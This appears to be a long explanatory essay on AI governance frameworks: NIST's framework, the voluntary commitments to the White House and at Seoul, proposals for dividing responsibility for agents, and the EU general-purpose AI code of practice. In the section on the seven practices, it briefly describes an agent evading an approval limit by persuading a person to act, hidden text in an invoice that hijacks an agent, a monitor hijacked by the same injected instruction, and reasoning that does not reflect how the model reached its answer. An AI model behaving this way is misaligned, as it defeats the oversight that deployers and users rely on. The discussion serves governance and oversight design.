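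The framework divides risk management into four functions. *Govern* means setting policies and assigning responsibility. *Map* means working out what the system is for, where it will operate and whom it could harm. *Measure* means testing the system and tracking the risks, and *manage* means deciding which risks to act on and acting. The manufacturer with the invoice agent might note, under *map*, that the agent reads documents written by strangers and can also send money. It would measure how often the agent accepts a fraudulent invoice, manage the risk with a payment cap, and, under *govern*, name the person who may switch the agent off. NIST left each organisation to decide how many wrong payments are too many.

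### What changed between the drafts

The initial draft of the NIST framework, published in March 2022, divided the qualities of a trustworthy system into three classes. Accuracy and robustness were technical characteristics, safety, privacy and freedom from bias were "socio-technical" ones, and fairness, accountability and transparency were guiding principles. This put fairness and freedom from bias in different classes, although a company that tests a recruitment tool for bias is usually trying to make it fair. The second draft, published in August 2022, dropped the classes and listed seven characteristics, including validity, safety, security and fairness.

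NIST also moved *govern* from last place to first, since an organisation with nobody in charge is unlikely to do the other three functions well. The practical guide, which was only a placeholder in the initial draft, became the separate online Playbook, so NIST could revise the advice without reopening the framework. These changes made the framework clearer, but none of them made it stricter.

### Who uses it

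Users of the framework do not have to register, and NIST does not certify them, so there is no count of adopters comparable to Verizon's figures for the card standard. The text is also flexible enough that a company can say it follows the framework after doing very little.

The strongest evidence that the NIST framework has been adopted is in state law. Colorado's AI act, as the legislature passed it in 2024, gave companies a defence if they had followed the framework or a comparable one and had found and corrected their own violation. Texas included a similar defence in a 2025 law, which refers to NIST's later supplement on generative AI. These defences give companies a reason to keep records showing that they followed the framework, which a purely voluntary text does not. They show that legislators trust the framework, but they are not evidence that companies using it cause less harm.

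### Did generative AI overtake the framework?

A common complaint is that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, made the framework outdated before it was published. The dates partly support this. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out four days after the second draft. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after the last formal comment period had closed and eight weeks before publication. The framework's definition of an AI system lists predictions, recommendations and decisions as examples of output, which fits a credit-scoring model better than a chatbot.

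NIST then took about as long again to catch up with generative AI. It formed a public working group on the technology in mid-2023 and requested information for a companion document that December. The draft NIST (2024) opened for comment the following spring listed 13 risks and more than 400 suggested actions. The final *Generative AI Profile*, published on 26 July 2024, listed 12 risks and just over 200 actions. It came 18 months after the framework and almost 20 months after ChatGPT's release.

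The profile is also the best argument in the framework's defence. NIST did not have to replace the four functions, and added the new actions under existing categories. The original framework lacked specific content, such as what to do about invented facts or instructions for building a weapon. A general framework dates slowly because it contains little about any particular technology, but for the same reason it gives little help to a company with a new kind of system until someone writes a supplement. NIST did not begin consulting specifically on the security of AI agents until January 2026.

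### Promises to the White House

President Biden's staff wanted something faster. In May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, including IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce, and Apple signed in July 2024. The administration said it had consulted 20 other governments, but it did not publish a draft or invite public comments.

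The companies made eight commitments. They promised to have people inside and outside the firm attack their models before release to find flaws, to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, to develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, and to publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. The last two commitments were to research risks to society and to use AI on large problems such as disease and climate change.

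The commitments were loosely worded. Those about particular models covered only models more powerful overall than any released by mid-2023. Few commitments included a deadline or a way to measure compliance, and the White House named no one to check them.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric to score the 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the companies scored zero.

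A firm with defences in place could still have received one of those zeros, because the researchers, like Staufer and colleagues, could credit only published material, and firms have good reason not to publish details of their defences. The low score is still a fair criticism of the commitment, because outsiders have little reason to trust a promise they cannot check. The method also favours large companies that publish a lot. Several of the later signatories do not train frontier models, so parts of the rubric suited them badly.

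### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments obtained more specific promises from AI companies at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies initially signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Zhipu AI from China, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Mistral from France, and four joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to include thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and the company's plans for staying below them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds.

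It is easy to check whether the signatories published their safety frameworks by the deadline. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tracks these documents, and its 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers twelve companies, all signatories. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the last days before the Paris summit. xAI issued a draft at the deadline, promised a final version within three months, and released it in August. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by some 30 governments, also counts twelve companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. By that measure, about three-fifths of the signatories kept their main promise, which was to publish a framework.

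Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, assessed the twelve documents in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored each one on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Nearly all the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would accept, or to say at what level of capability they would pause development. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall with known methods.

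SaferAI's criteria are stricter than the Seoul commitments. The commitments include setting thresholds, but these need not be numerical, so a company could score 20 per cent and still have kept its word. The study is therefore better evidence about the commitments than about the companies' honesty. Each signatory set its own thresholds and so could also change them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more capable models until adequate safeguards were ready, and instead separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Neither change clearly breaks the Seoul commitments, which let companies revise their frameworks.

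Disputes about individual models depended on terms the commitments did not define. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, labelling the first version experimental, and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, while Google maintained that it was meeting its public commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier. The commitments do not specify whether an experimental version counts as a release or who decides where the frontier is, and an ISO committee would probably have spent months defining both terms.

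### Breadth, precision and compliance

| | Who took part | How precise the text is | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| European guidelines | 52 members and over 500 commenters | Seven requirements and a list of questions, with no pass mark | Parts became binding law five years later |
| NIST framework | Over 240 organisations, with NIST deciding | Four functions broken into detailed outcomes, with no limits on risk | No count of users, but legal defences in some states |
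| White House commitments | 16 companies and the US government | Eight promises, few with a date or a measure | Average score a little over half |
| Seoul commitments | 20 companies and two host governments | A dated duty to publish, with thresholds left to each company | Twelve companies published, with quality scores of 8 to 35 per cent |

The White House commitments came from the narrowest process and are mostly vague, which suggests that broad consultation is not what makes a text vague and that consulting only a few companies does not make it precise. The Seoul commitments were more precise on one point because the governments asked for a document by a set date. Any of the other three texts could have included a similar duty.

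Participation had more effect on which topics the texts covered. Consumer groups and academics put citizen scoring and facial recognition on the European agenda, and legislation eventually addressed both. The company commitments mostly cover what a developer does with its own model. They barely address the organisation that buys an agent built on that model, or the person whose application or invoice the agent handles, and neither had taken part in the discussions.

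The evidence on compliance is uneven for a related reason. Researchers could score the White House and Seoul signatories because each had made a promise in its own name. The European guidelines and the NIST framework are written for everyone who builds or uses AI, so no one can show that a particular company has broken them. A standard for an agent with a developer, an integrator, a cloud provider and a deployer would need participation from all four and a named party for each duty.

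## 2023 to 2025: first proposals for dividing responsibility for agents

In December 2023, OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early attempt to assign duties to each party responsible for an agent. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues proposed seven practices that could become an agreed minimum for anyone who builds or uses an agent. They thanked 24 people for comments, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the philosopher Seth Lazar. They offered the list as the start of a wider discussion because they believed AI developers "cannot answer these questions alone, nor should they".

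### Degrees of agenticness

Shavit and colleagues draw no line between agents and other AI systems. They write of "agenticness", the degree to which a system can achieve complex goals in complex environments, adapting as it goes, with little direct supervision. It has four components:

- *Goal complexity* is higher for a system that answers questions about law and programming than for one that only sorts questions into those two subjects.
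- *Environmental complexity* is higher for a program that plays any board game well than for one that plays only chess.
- *Adaptability* is what a human service representative has and a rule-based phone system lacks when a customer makes an unexpected request.
- *Independent execution* is greater in a car that can drive itself in some conditions than in one that always needs a driver.

A sliding scale suits a technology that keeps changing, but a standard based on one has no set point at which a duty begins. Staufer and colleagues later had to set their own threshold before they could count agents.

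The paper's three main parties are the model developer, the "system deployer" and the user. The system deployer builds and runs the software around the model, so it corresponds to the system integrator in the invoice example. The manufacturer and its clerk would both count as the user. The cloud provider and outsiders such as the bank have smaller roles.

Two firms can share the role of system deployer. If a company builds a scheduling assistant on OpenAI's platform, OpenAI runs the service that connects the model to tools, and the other company writes the instructions and the user interface. Shavit and colleagues left open how the two should divide the duties. Responsibility may also depend on the setting. A doctor who uses a diagnostic agent in a hospital might bear more of it than a patient who uses one at home, where more might fall on the maker of the app.

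### The plane ticket to Japan

The paper opens with a hypothetical mistake. A user outside Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

The developer could have trained a more reliable model. The integrator could have blocked purchases the user had not approved. The user could have refused to let an unreliable system spend money, and the airline could have asked a human to confirm. Afterwards each can blame the other three, and the loss may fall on a party that could have done little to prevent it.

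The prospect of sharing a loss weakens each party's reason to prevent it, which adds to the problem of assigning blame afterwards. In an invented example, the mistake costs 900 and has a 10 per cent chance of happening. A confirmation step that costs 30 would cut the chance to 2 per cent, reducing the expected loss by 72, from 90 to 18.

Suppose the developer, the integrator and the user each bear a third of any loss. Whoever pays for the confirmation step spends 30 and saves only 24, while the other two save 24 each without paying. So nobody pays, although the three together would gain 42 if one of them did. If only two parties shared the loss, the one that paid would save 36, which is more than the 30 it spent. Long supply chains therefore make this problem worse.

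### Baseline, liability and contract

Shavit and colleagues wanted society to agree on a baseline of good practice for each party, so that after a harm it would be clear who had fallen short. Suppose the baseline makes the integrator responsible for the confirmation step, and an integrator that skips it must bear the whole loss. Skipping the step now costs the integrator 90 on average. Adding it costs 30 plus a third of the remaining expected loss of 18, for a total of 36, so the integrator adds it. Without the penalty, the integrator would skip the step despite the baseline, because adding it would mean spending 30 to save 24.

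A liability rule can make one party bear the loss without specifying any precautions. An integrator that always had to pay would spend 30 on the precaution to save 72, and would be free to look for a cheaper one. But a start-up with assets of only 300 cannot lose more than that, so the precaution would again save it only 24, less than its cost of 30. The rule's effect also depends on what the liable party can do. A user who bears the full 900 cannot rewrite the agent's software, but could pay the integrator for a safer version or go without the agent.

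The three parties could agree by contract to contribute 10 each, which would save each of them 24. This needs no new law, but the agreement is not worth making if negotiating it costs each party more than 14. Contracts also do little for people who never signed them. If the agent had spent a stranger's money and the law gave the stranger no claim, the three parties would lose nothing and have no financial reason to pay for precautions.

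Shavit and colleagues did not firmly recommend any of these routes. They asked only that at least one person or organisation be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated.

More than two years later, model developers and deployers still disagreed about which of them was better placed to prevent harm from agents. *Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026) drew on interviews with 15 people at 11 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and called liability the most contested issue in the field. Model developers wanted responsibility to lie close to where the agent acts, and said that their contracts restrict what they can observe in customers' systems. Deployers replied that developers design the guardrails and determine how anyone can use the agents.

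Some interviewees also doubted that the industry could settle the matter through discussion. A start-up founder told Mohanty that smaller deployers had no forum for discussing norms, and a technology executive said that fear of antitrust investigations was holding back coordination. The interviewees were few, and many were policy staff with a position to defend, but their complaints concern the negotiations that a baseline or a contract would require.

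### The seven practices

*Evaluating whether the agent suits the task* falls to the integrator or the user. Agents often have to take many correct actions in a row, so small error rates add up. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete twenty steps without a mistake only about 82 per cent of the time. An agent that passes separate tests of each subtask may still fail to chain them together. Shavit and colleagues saw few better options than testing the whole agent in conditions close to real use. They did not settle how much testing is enough, or which tests the integrator can expect the model developer to have done.

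*Limiting the agent's actions and requiring approval* involves all three parties. The integrator decides what the agent may never do and what needs a person's consent, the user gives that consent, and the developer can train some limits into the model. The integrator can also make the agent stop at intervals until someone reauthorises it. But a user who has to approve many actions may stop reading them, and an agent might get around a limit by emailing someone and persuading them to take the forbidden action. The paper leaves open which actions should always need approval and how to keep approval from becoming a formality.

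*Default behaviours* are mainly the developer's job. Unless the user says otherwise, a model might assume that people would rather not spend money. It might also choose the least disruptive way to reach a goal and ask when it is unsure. Such defaults could well have prevented the plane ticket purchase, but an agent that asks too many questions is tiresome to use and may collect sensitive information. Shavit and colleagues could not say how to divide responsibility when an integrator uses a model in a kind of agent that the model's developer never intended.

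*Legibility* means that the integrator shows the user what the agent did and why. Language models can write out their reasoning, but the text does not always match how the model reached its answer, and it can be too long to follow. A plain list of actions is easier to check. Open questions include whether integrators should have to reveal the reasoning, and whether agents should have to reason and communicate with one another in ordinary language so that people can audit them.

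*Automatic monitoring* uses a second AI system to read the agent's reasoning and actions. The integrator can offer this as a service, or the user can set it up. If the monitor is the same model as the agent, running costs may double, which tempts competing integrators to economise. A smaller model is cheaper but may miss more. A malicious instruction that takes control of the agent could also take control of the monitor when the monitor reads the instruction. Nobody had a reliable way to check a monitor. The logs a monitor needs may also expose users' private information.

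*Attributability* would give each agent an identifier traceable to an accountable person or company. A bank could require this identifier before accepting a payment, while low-stakes uses could remain anonymous. No party in the chain can create such a system alone. Shavit and colleagues asked whether existing institutions, such as the certificate authorities that verify websites' identities, could adapt to run it, but did not choose one.

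*Interruptibility* requires the integrator to let the user stop the agent at any time, or withdraw one permission, such as access to a bank account. Stopping halfway can cause problems. For example, an agent arranging a meeting for five people may have sent only two invitations, so it should have a message ready for the two people invited. If the user cannot or will not stop a harmful agent, the integrator or the data centre can do so, and might bear some of the responsibility if it does not. The paper does not settle when outsiders may shut down someone else's agent, or what records a data centre would need to find the right one.

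Shavit and colleagues left out methods for stopping attackers from hijacking an agent, although they expected this to be a significant challenge. The hidden text in the fraudulent invoice is an attack of this kind. Requiring approval for new bank details would help against it, but a company could adopt all seven practices and still have no defence designed specifically to prevent hijacking.

### What integrators and cloud providers control

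The integrator has a leading role in most of the seven practices, and the developer mainly in one. This suits OpenAI as a model developer, though it also runs its own agents. There is also a good technical reason for it. The integrator sets up the agent's credentials, so it can let the invoice agent read the accounts without being able to pay anyone. It can log each command sent to the accounting package together with the response, which the model's host cannot do, and it can link each action to the clerk who started the job. It can also stop a single job, whereas a developer that closes an account may stop every agent the integrator runs. The 2026 Singapore Consensus again raised the question of who holds which controls.

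Cloud providers have broader but cruder powers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists four: protecting AI systems from theft and attack, keeping records of who uses how much computing power, verifying customers' identities, and cutting off those who break the rules. A provider can probably distinguish the training of a model from its everyday use by looking at billing and hardware data. It cannot confirm that a customer ran a particular safety test without access to the customer's code and data.

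Heim and colleagues were thinking of the largest AI models, which need enough computing power for a cloud provider to notice them. An agent that handles a few hundred invoices a week would use too little to be noticed, so a provider would probably act against it only after a complaint.

### Shared responsibility in the cloud

Cloud companies already divide security duties with their customers, under an arrangement they call the shared-responsibility model. The US National Security Agency describes it in *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024). The division depends on what the customer buys:

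| Service | The cloud provider secures | The customer secures |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Buildings, machines and the separation between customers | Operating system, applications and network settings |
| Platform | The above, plus the operating system and platform software | Its own application code and settings |
| Finished software | The above, plus the application | Settings and access |

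In all three cases, the customer remains responsible for its own data and accounts and for deciding who may use them.

Under the model, each side has a list of its responsibilities, which most parties to an agent lack. But the NSA warns that customers often believe the provider covers more than it does, and so leave gaps. Cloud platforms carry out customers' instructions without anyone at the provider checking them, and providers are not responsible for detecting an intrusion that a customer's mistake made possible. Customers usually cannot test the provider's infrastructure and have to rely on outside assessments. A provider's update can also weaken security without any action by the customer.

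The cloud model suits agents even less well because it divides responsibility between only two parties, the provider and the customer, and assumes that software does what its owner configured it to do. If an invoice agent with valid credentials pays the wrong supplier, the provider sees only normal use of the service, and neither party has been assigned responsibility for the AI model's poor judgement.

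Two industry groups have tried to extend the lists. *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), whose contributors include Anthropic, Cisco, IBM and Meta, divides an AI system into five layers, from business use down to the model. It assigns exactly one responsible party to each component, so that no party can claim a task belonged to someone else. But in CoSAI's own example of a chatbot that leaks personal data after an attack, the model provider, the platform provider, the application developer and the organisation that deployed the chatbot are each still responsible for part of the problem. A company that follows the framework knows which defences it has to maintain, but the four could still argue over how much of the loss each should bear.

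The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) deals with this by adding an "Agent Owner", who is ultimately accountable for everything the agent does and cannot transfer that accountability. The model builds on a catalogue of 247 security objectives across five roles. A single owner solves the problem of the shared loss if the owner has the money to pay and enough bargaining power to make suppliers take precautions, but a mid-sized manufacturer may have neither.

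### Infrastructure outside the agent

Some precautions cannot be taken by any one company alone. Chan and colleagues compare them to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer no matter who is driving, whereas driving lessons improve individual drivers. They propose shared systems that would attribute agents' actions to someone, shape how agents deal with others, and respond when something goes wrong.

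*Identity binding* links an agent to a legal person, much as a number plate links a car to its registered keeper. Someone first confirms who the person or company is, and a technical link then ties that identity to the agent or to particular actions. The identity need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only under set conditions, such as a legal claim. Existing logins do part of this job, but each works for only one service, so they cannot connect an agent's conduct across websites. They also cannot connect an agent with the agents it creates. A separate *agent ID* could do both, and several groups have since begun writing specifications for one.

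*Certification* would let a supplier check a claim about an agent before dealing with it, for example that a person reviews its payments. Chan and colleagues cite the discouraging precedent of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one. Careless operators had the most to gain from a certificate that required little of them. A standard for agents that relies on certificates would therefore also need rules for certifiers.

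An *oversight layer* includes a monitor, which detects when an agent needs help, and a control panel, through which a person can step in. An integrator can build one without anyone else's agreement. *Agent channels* would separate agents' traffic from that of people, so that a payment service could shut out all agents during an attack and keep serving its human customers. Websites would have to build these channels, and agents would have to use them. Chan and colleagues suggest acting early, while websites designed for people are still awkward for agents to use, which would make a dedicated channel attractive.

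### A survey of 51 experts

Before OpenAI's paper appeared, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI surveyed experts to find out how much they agreed on what leading AI companies should do. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, chosen for their knowledge rather than at random, and received 51 replies between 26 April and 8 May 2023. The questions were about companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks), not about agents in particular.

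Respondents rated their agreement with up to 50 statements on a five-point scale. Seven practices had 98 per cent agreement. They included assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities, having outsiders audit models, restricting unsafe uses and hiring people to attack a model in search of flaws. On average, 85 per cent agreed with a statement and fewer than 5 per cent disagreed. Company employees were more enthusiastic than academics, perhaps because some statements described what their employers already did or planned to do.

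These figures are weak evidence that the same people could have agreed on a specification. A statement that companies should commission outside audits does not specify who chooses the auditor, how much the auditor may see, or what happens if the model fails. One respondent might have ticked "strongly agree" while imagining a week of testing through the public product, and another while imagining three months with full access to the model. The survey took a median of 11 minutes, and respondents did not have to commit their employers to any spending.

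Responses to the least popular statements support the same conclusion. On a scale from minus 2 to 2, support averaged 0.4 for telling other AI companies about a forthcoming model and 0.7 for letting rival companies scrutinise one another, compared with 1.8 for outside audits. Support was lower for practices that would affect a company's competitive position, and specifying a practice in detail tends to reveal such effects. The two lower averages were still above zero, so respondents had doubts about these ideas but did not reject them.

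Later events suggest that a survey can predict which topics will get onto the agenda. Within three months, the companies at the White House had promised to let outsiders attack their models before release, but the text included few ways to measure whether they had done so. The Do Not Track group had faced a similar problem, since its members broadly supported giving people a choice but did not agree on what "tracking" meant. Schuett and colleagues said they wanted only to help identify good practices that standards bodies could later turn into standards.

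### What companies disclose about their agents

*The AI Agent Index* gives some idea of companies' progress by the end of 2025. For the first edition, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found plenty of information about what agents could do but little about their safety. For the latest edition, Staufer and colleagues chose 30 widely used agents from 95 candidates: 12 chat assistants, 5 agents that operate a web browser or device, and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents.

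Seven researchers recorded 45 kinds of information about each agent, and at least one other person checked every entry. The companies had four weeks to correct the results. Only 23 per cent replied, and only four companies gave substantive comments.

Several of the entries correspond to practices that Shavit and colleagues had proposed two years earlier:

| Practice | What the 30 agents' public documents showed |
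|---|---|
| Evaluation | 5 disclosed internal safety results, and 3 had documented outside testing |
| Approval | 3 asked before editing files or running commands, and 4 asked before steps such as payment |
| Legibility | 10 showed detailed records of their actions, and 6 showed only summaries of their reasoning |
| Attributability | 7 published stable identifiers that a website could check |
| Interruptibility | 20 had a documented way to pause or stop, and 4 that act on their own had none |

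By this count, one in six agents came with internal safety results, while two in three came with a documented way to stop them. The shared-loss example helps explain the difference. A stop button is useful to the customer who pays for the agent, whereas identification mainly helps the websites the agent visits, which may use it to block the agent. Six agents presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically so that websites could confirm where the requests came from.

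Safety information was scarcest for business platforms, which an integrator might use to build the invoice agent. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 66 per cent of these platforms' safety entries, compared with 44 per cent for chat assistants. The platforms tended to leave safety measures to the customer. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, requires approval for an agent's actions by default, but customers can turn this off, and agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. HubSpot named the company that tested the system's security by trying to break in, but did not publish the method or the results, so customers would have to decide whether to turn off approval without that information.

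## 2024 to 2026: the European code of practice for general-purpose AI

European law requires some testing and disclosure from the companies that train the models inside agents. Since August 2025, the AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms build into their products. These developers must document their models, with some exemptions for open-source ones, and adopt a copyright policy.

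Developers of the most capable models have further duties, because the Act treats those models as a possible source of "systemic risk". This roughly means large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society that stems from a model's advanced capabilities. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its infrastructure secure. Legislators covered these duties in a few lines of the Act, left the detail to a voluntary code of practice, and asked the Commission's AI Office to organise the drafting. The drafting became probably the largest consultation yet on AI safety rules.

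### Thirteen drafters and nearly 1,000 participants

According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 participants joined the online opening session on 30 September 2024. They came from model developers, firms that build on other companies' models, trade associations, civil society, copyright holders and universities. Member states followed the work through the AI Board, where their representatives meet, and public bodies from outside the EU attended as observers.

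The AI Office set up four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance inside companies. It then chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs from expert applicants, looking for expertise, independence (including the absence of financial interests), and a balance of gender and geography. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance.

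These 13 people wrote the code. The other participants could speak in meetings, answer polls and comment in writing, but they had no vote on the text. In this respect the process was closer to NIST's than to ISO's or the IETF's, except that outside experts, rather than officials, drafted the text.

| Date | Step | Written comments |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Consultation before drafting closes | 427 submissions |
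| 14 November 2024 | First draft | 354 submissions by 28 November |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | 336 submissions by 15 January |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | Due by 30 March |
| 10 July 2025 | Final code | None |

Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft of the code and less than three to comment on the third, while ISO and the IEC usually allow eight. After comments on the first draft closed, the chairs had three weeks to deal with 354 submissions, or about 27 each if divided equally, before they published the second draft. In their opening statement to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they acknowledged the short time and described most of their changes as clarifications and added detail. The European Commission had asked the chairs in its call for participants only to synthesise the comments, whereas an ISO committee must answer each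 one.

The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, and the chairs missed it by about ten weeks. They still finished within ten months of the opening session, while NIST took 18 months to produce its framework.

Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs in each drafting round. In the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), officials explained that the code was mainly addressed to these companies and that they should be able to discuss it directly with the drafters. The workshops followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised all participants summary minutes.

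### The list of systemic risks

The chairs changed several important provisions between November and July:

| Provision | November 2024 | March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that every developer of a top model must assess | Six, including large-scale discrimination | Discrimination becomes optional | Four, without discrimination |
| Outside testing before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | Outside assessment unless the model is sufficiently safe | Outside evaluation with two exemptions |
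| Performance indicators | Planned | Dropped | None |

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) listed six risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over autonomous models; the automation of AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination. In December the chairs split the list in two. Companies would have to assess the first group, the systemic risks, but could choose whether to consider the second, which included threats to infrastructure and fundamental rights.

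The split gave companies a new reason to lobby, since a risk in the second group would require much less of them. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory with the German organisation LobbyControl, reports that Google and Microsoft sent confidential papers to EU member states asking, in identical wording, for discrimination to move to the optional group. The chairs moved it there in the March draft.

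Civil society groups protested, as did current and former members of the European Parliament. In a letter quoted by ANSA (2025), members of the Parliament accused the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" a law that legislators had already agreed on. The members could cite the Act's definition of systemic risk, which mentions fundamental rights, but the companies could cite the same definition's requirement that a systemic risk be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Discrimination meets that requirement less clearly than help with a biological weapon does, because a recruitment tool built on a much older model can also discriminate against thousands of applicants.

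The critics got part of what they wanted. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the final code requires every developer to assess four named risks: cyberattacks, the weapons group, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks their models' capabilities could create and decide whether these meet the Act's criteria for systemic risk. A company therefore has to consider discrimination if its model could cause it, but unlike under the November draft, it can conclude that the risk is not systemic.

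### Outside evaluators

The chairs' first proposal on outside evaluation, in the November draft, was tentative. It would have committed companies to enough independent expert testing before release, by the AI Office or other qualified evaluators. The chairs then asked when outside testing would be unnecessary, who counted as a suitable evaluator, and how to write a rule for an industry that barely existed.

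By March the drafters had a firmer text. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) required a company to obtain an independent outside assessment before putting a top model on the market, unless it could show that the model was sufficiently safe. Once the model was on the market, the company had to help outsiders look for further risks. Technology industry bodies called the outside assessments "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Some in the industry asked in their submissions for outside assessment to be only one optional method, mainly for companies that lacked the expertise to assess their own models.

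The think tank interface argued for a stricter rule that would require outside assessment by default and exempt a company only if it had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. It reasoned that new evaluation firms would enter the market only if they could count on demand.

The final text is closer to that position than to the industry's. The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions from outside evaluation. A company can skip it if it demonstrates that its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the code, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The first exemption makes sense for a minor update and would be hard to claim for a model much more capable than any earlier one. But "similarly safe" depends partly on benchmark scores, and two models with similar scores may behave differently once an integrator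 connects them to a payment system.

### Fewer measures and less publicity

The chairs had planned three layers of detail, with performance indicators at the bottom to show whether a company had kept each commitment. They included some example indicators in December. In March they dropped the indicators, told participants not to expect any in the final version, and said they had sharpened the companies' reporting duties instead.

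They also cut back what companies had to publish. The November draft required each company to publish its safety framework and its report on each top model, removing only passages that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. The March draft required companies to publish information only where necessary for assessing and reducing systemic risks. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which belonged to three of the working groups, complained in its comments to the AI Office that the draft was moving away from the Act's commitment to transparency.

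Together these changes moved much of the checking from the public to the regulator. Wang and colleagues could score the White House signatories because the companies had promised public action. Under the European code, much of the evidence goes only to the AI Office, which can demand more but needs enough staff to review it.

### The charge of privileged access

An opinion article in Euronews (2024) warned before drafting began that the extra workshops would let model developers dominate, and that much would depend on the chairs' independence. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory published evidence that companies had much better access than everyone else.

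About 15 American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported invitation list for the developers' workshops. Some 350 other organisations had to rely on the working groups and the crowded general sessions. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool, other participants voted on the questions, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or post written comments during a meeting. According to the group's sources, the promised minutes of the developers' workshops never arrived.

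Small organisations also struggled with the practical arrangements. Some had to apply to speak about a document before they had received it. The European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants to help it find allies. It did not get one, so its secretary general wrote down names from the screen during meetings. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the March draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders left the process, but others stayed because they feared the code would become weaker without them.

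Campaigners also complained about the consultants who helped the AI Office run the consultation. One of them, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024 while it was doing this work. Another, Intellera, belonged to Accenture, which works closely with several model developers. The third, the think tank CEPS, had large technology companies as paying members. Insiders said that the consultants mostly organised meetings and summarised comments, but the summaries mattered because 13 people had three weeks to read hundreds of submissions. A public management professor whom the campaigners consulted said that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman.

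The Commission did not reply to the investigators before they published, but it had already defended the arrangement. It said that developers attended separate workshops, in addition to the general sessions, because the code was addressed to them. The chairs stressed that they were independent and had no financial interests in the outcome. In a statement with the final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, those responsible for the safety chapter described themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking.

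Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. Other participants did heavily outnumber developers in the general sessions, but the campaigners were concerned with time spent with the drafters, because thirty companies in a workshop may influence a text more than a thousand people listening to a video call.

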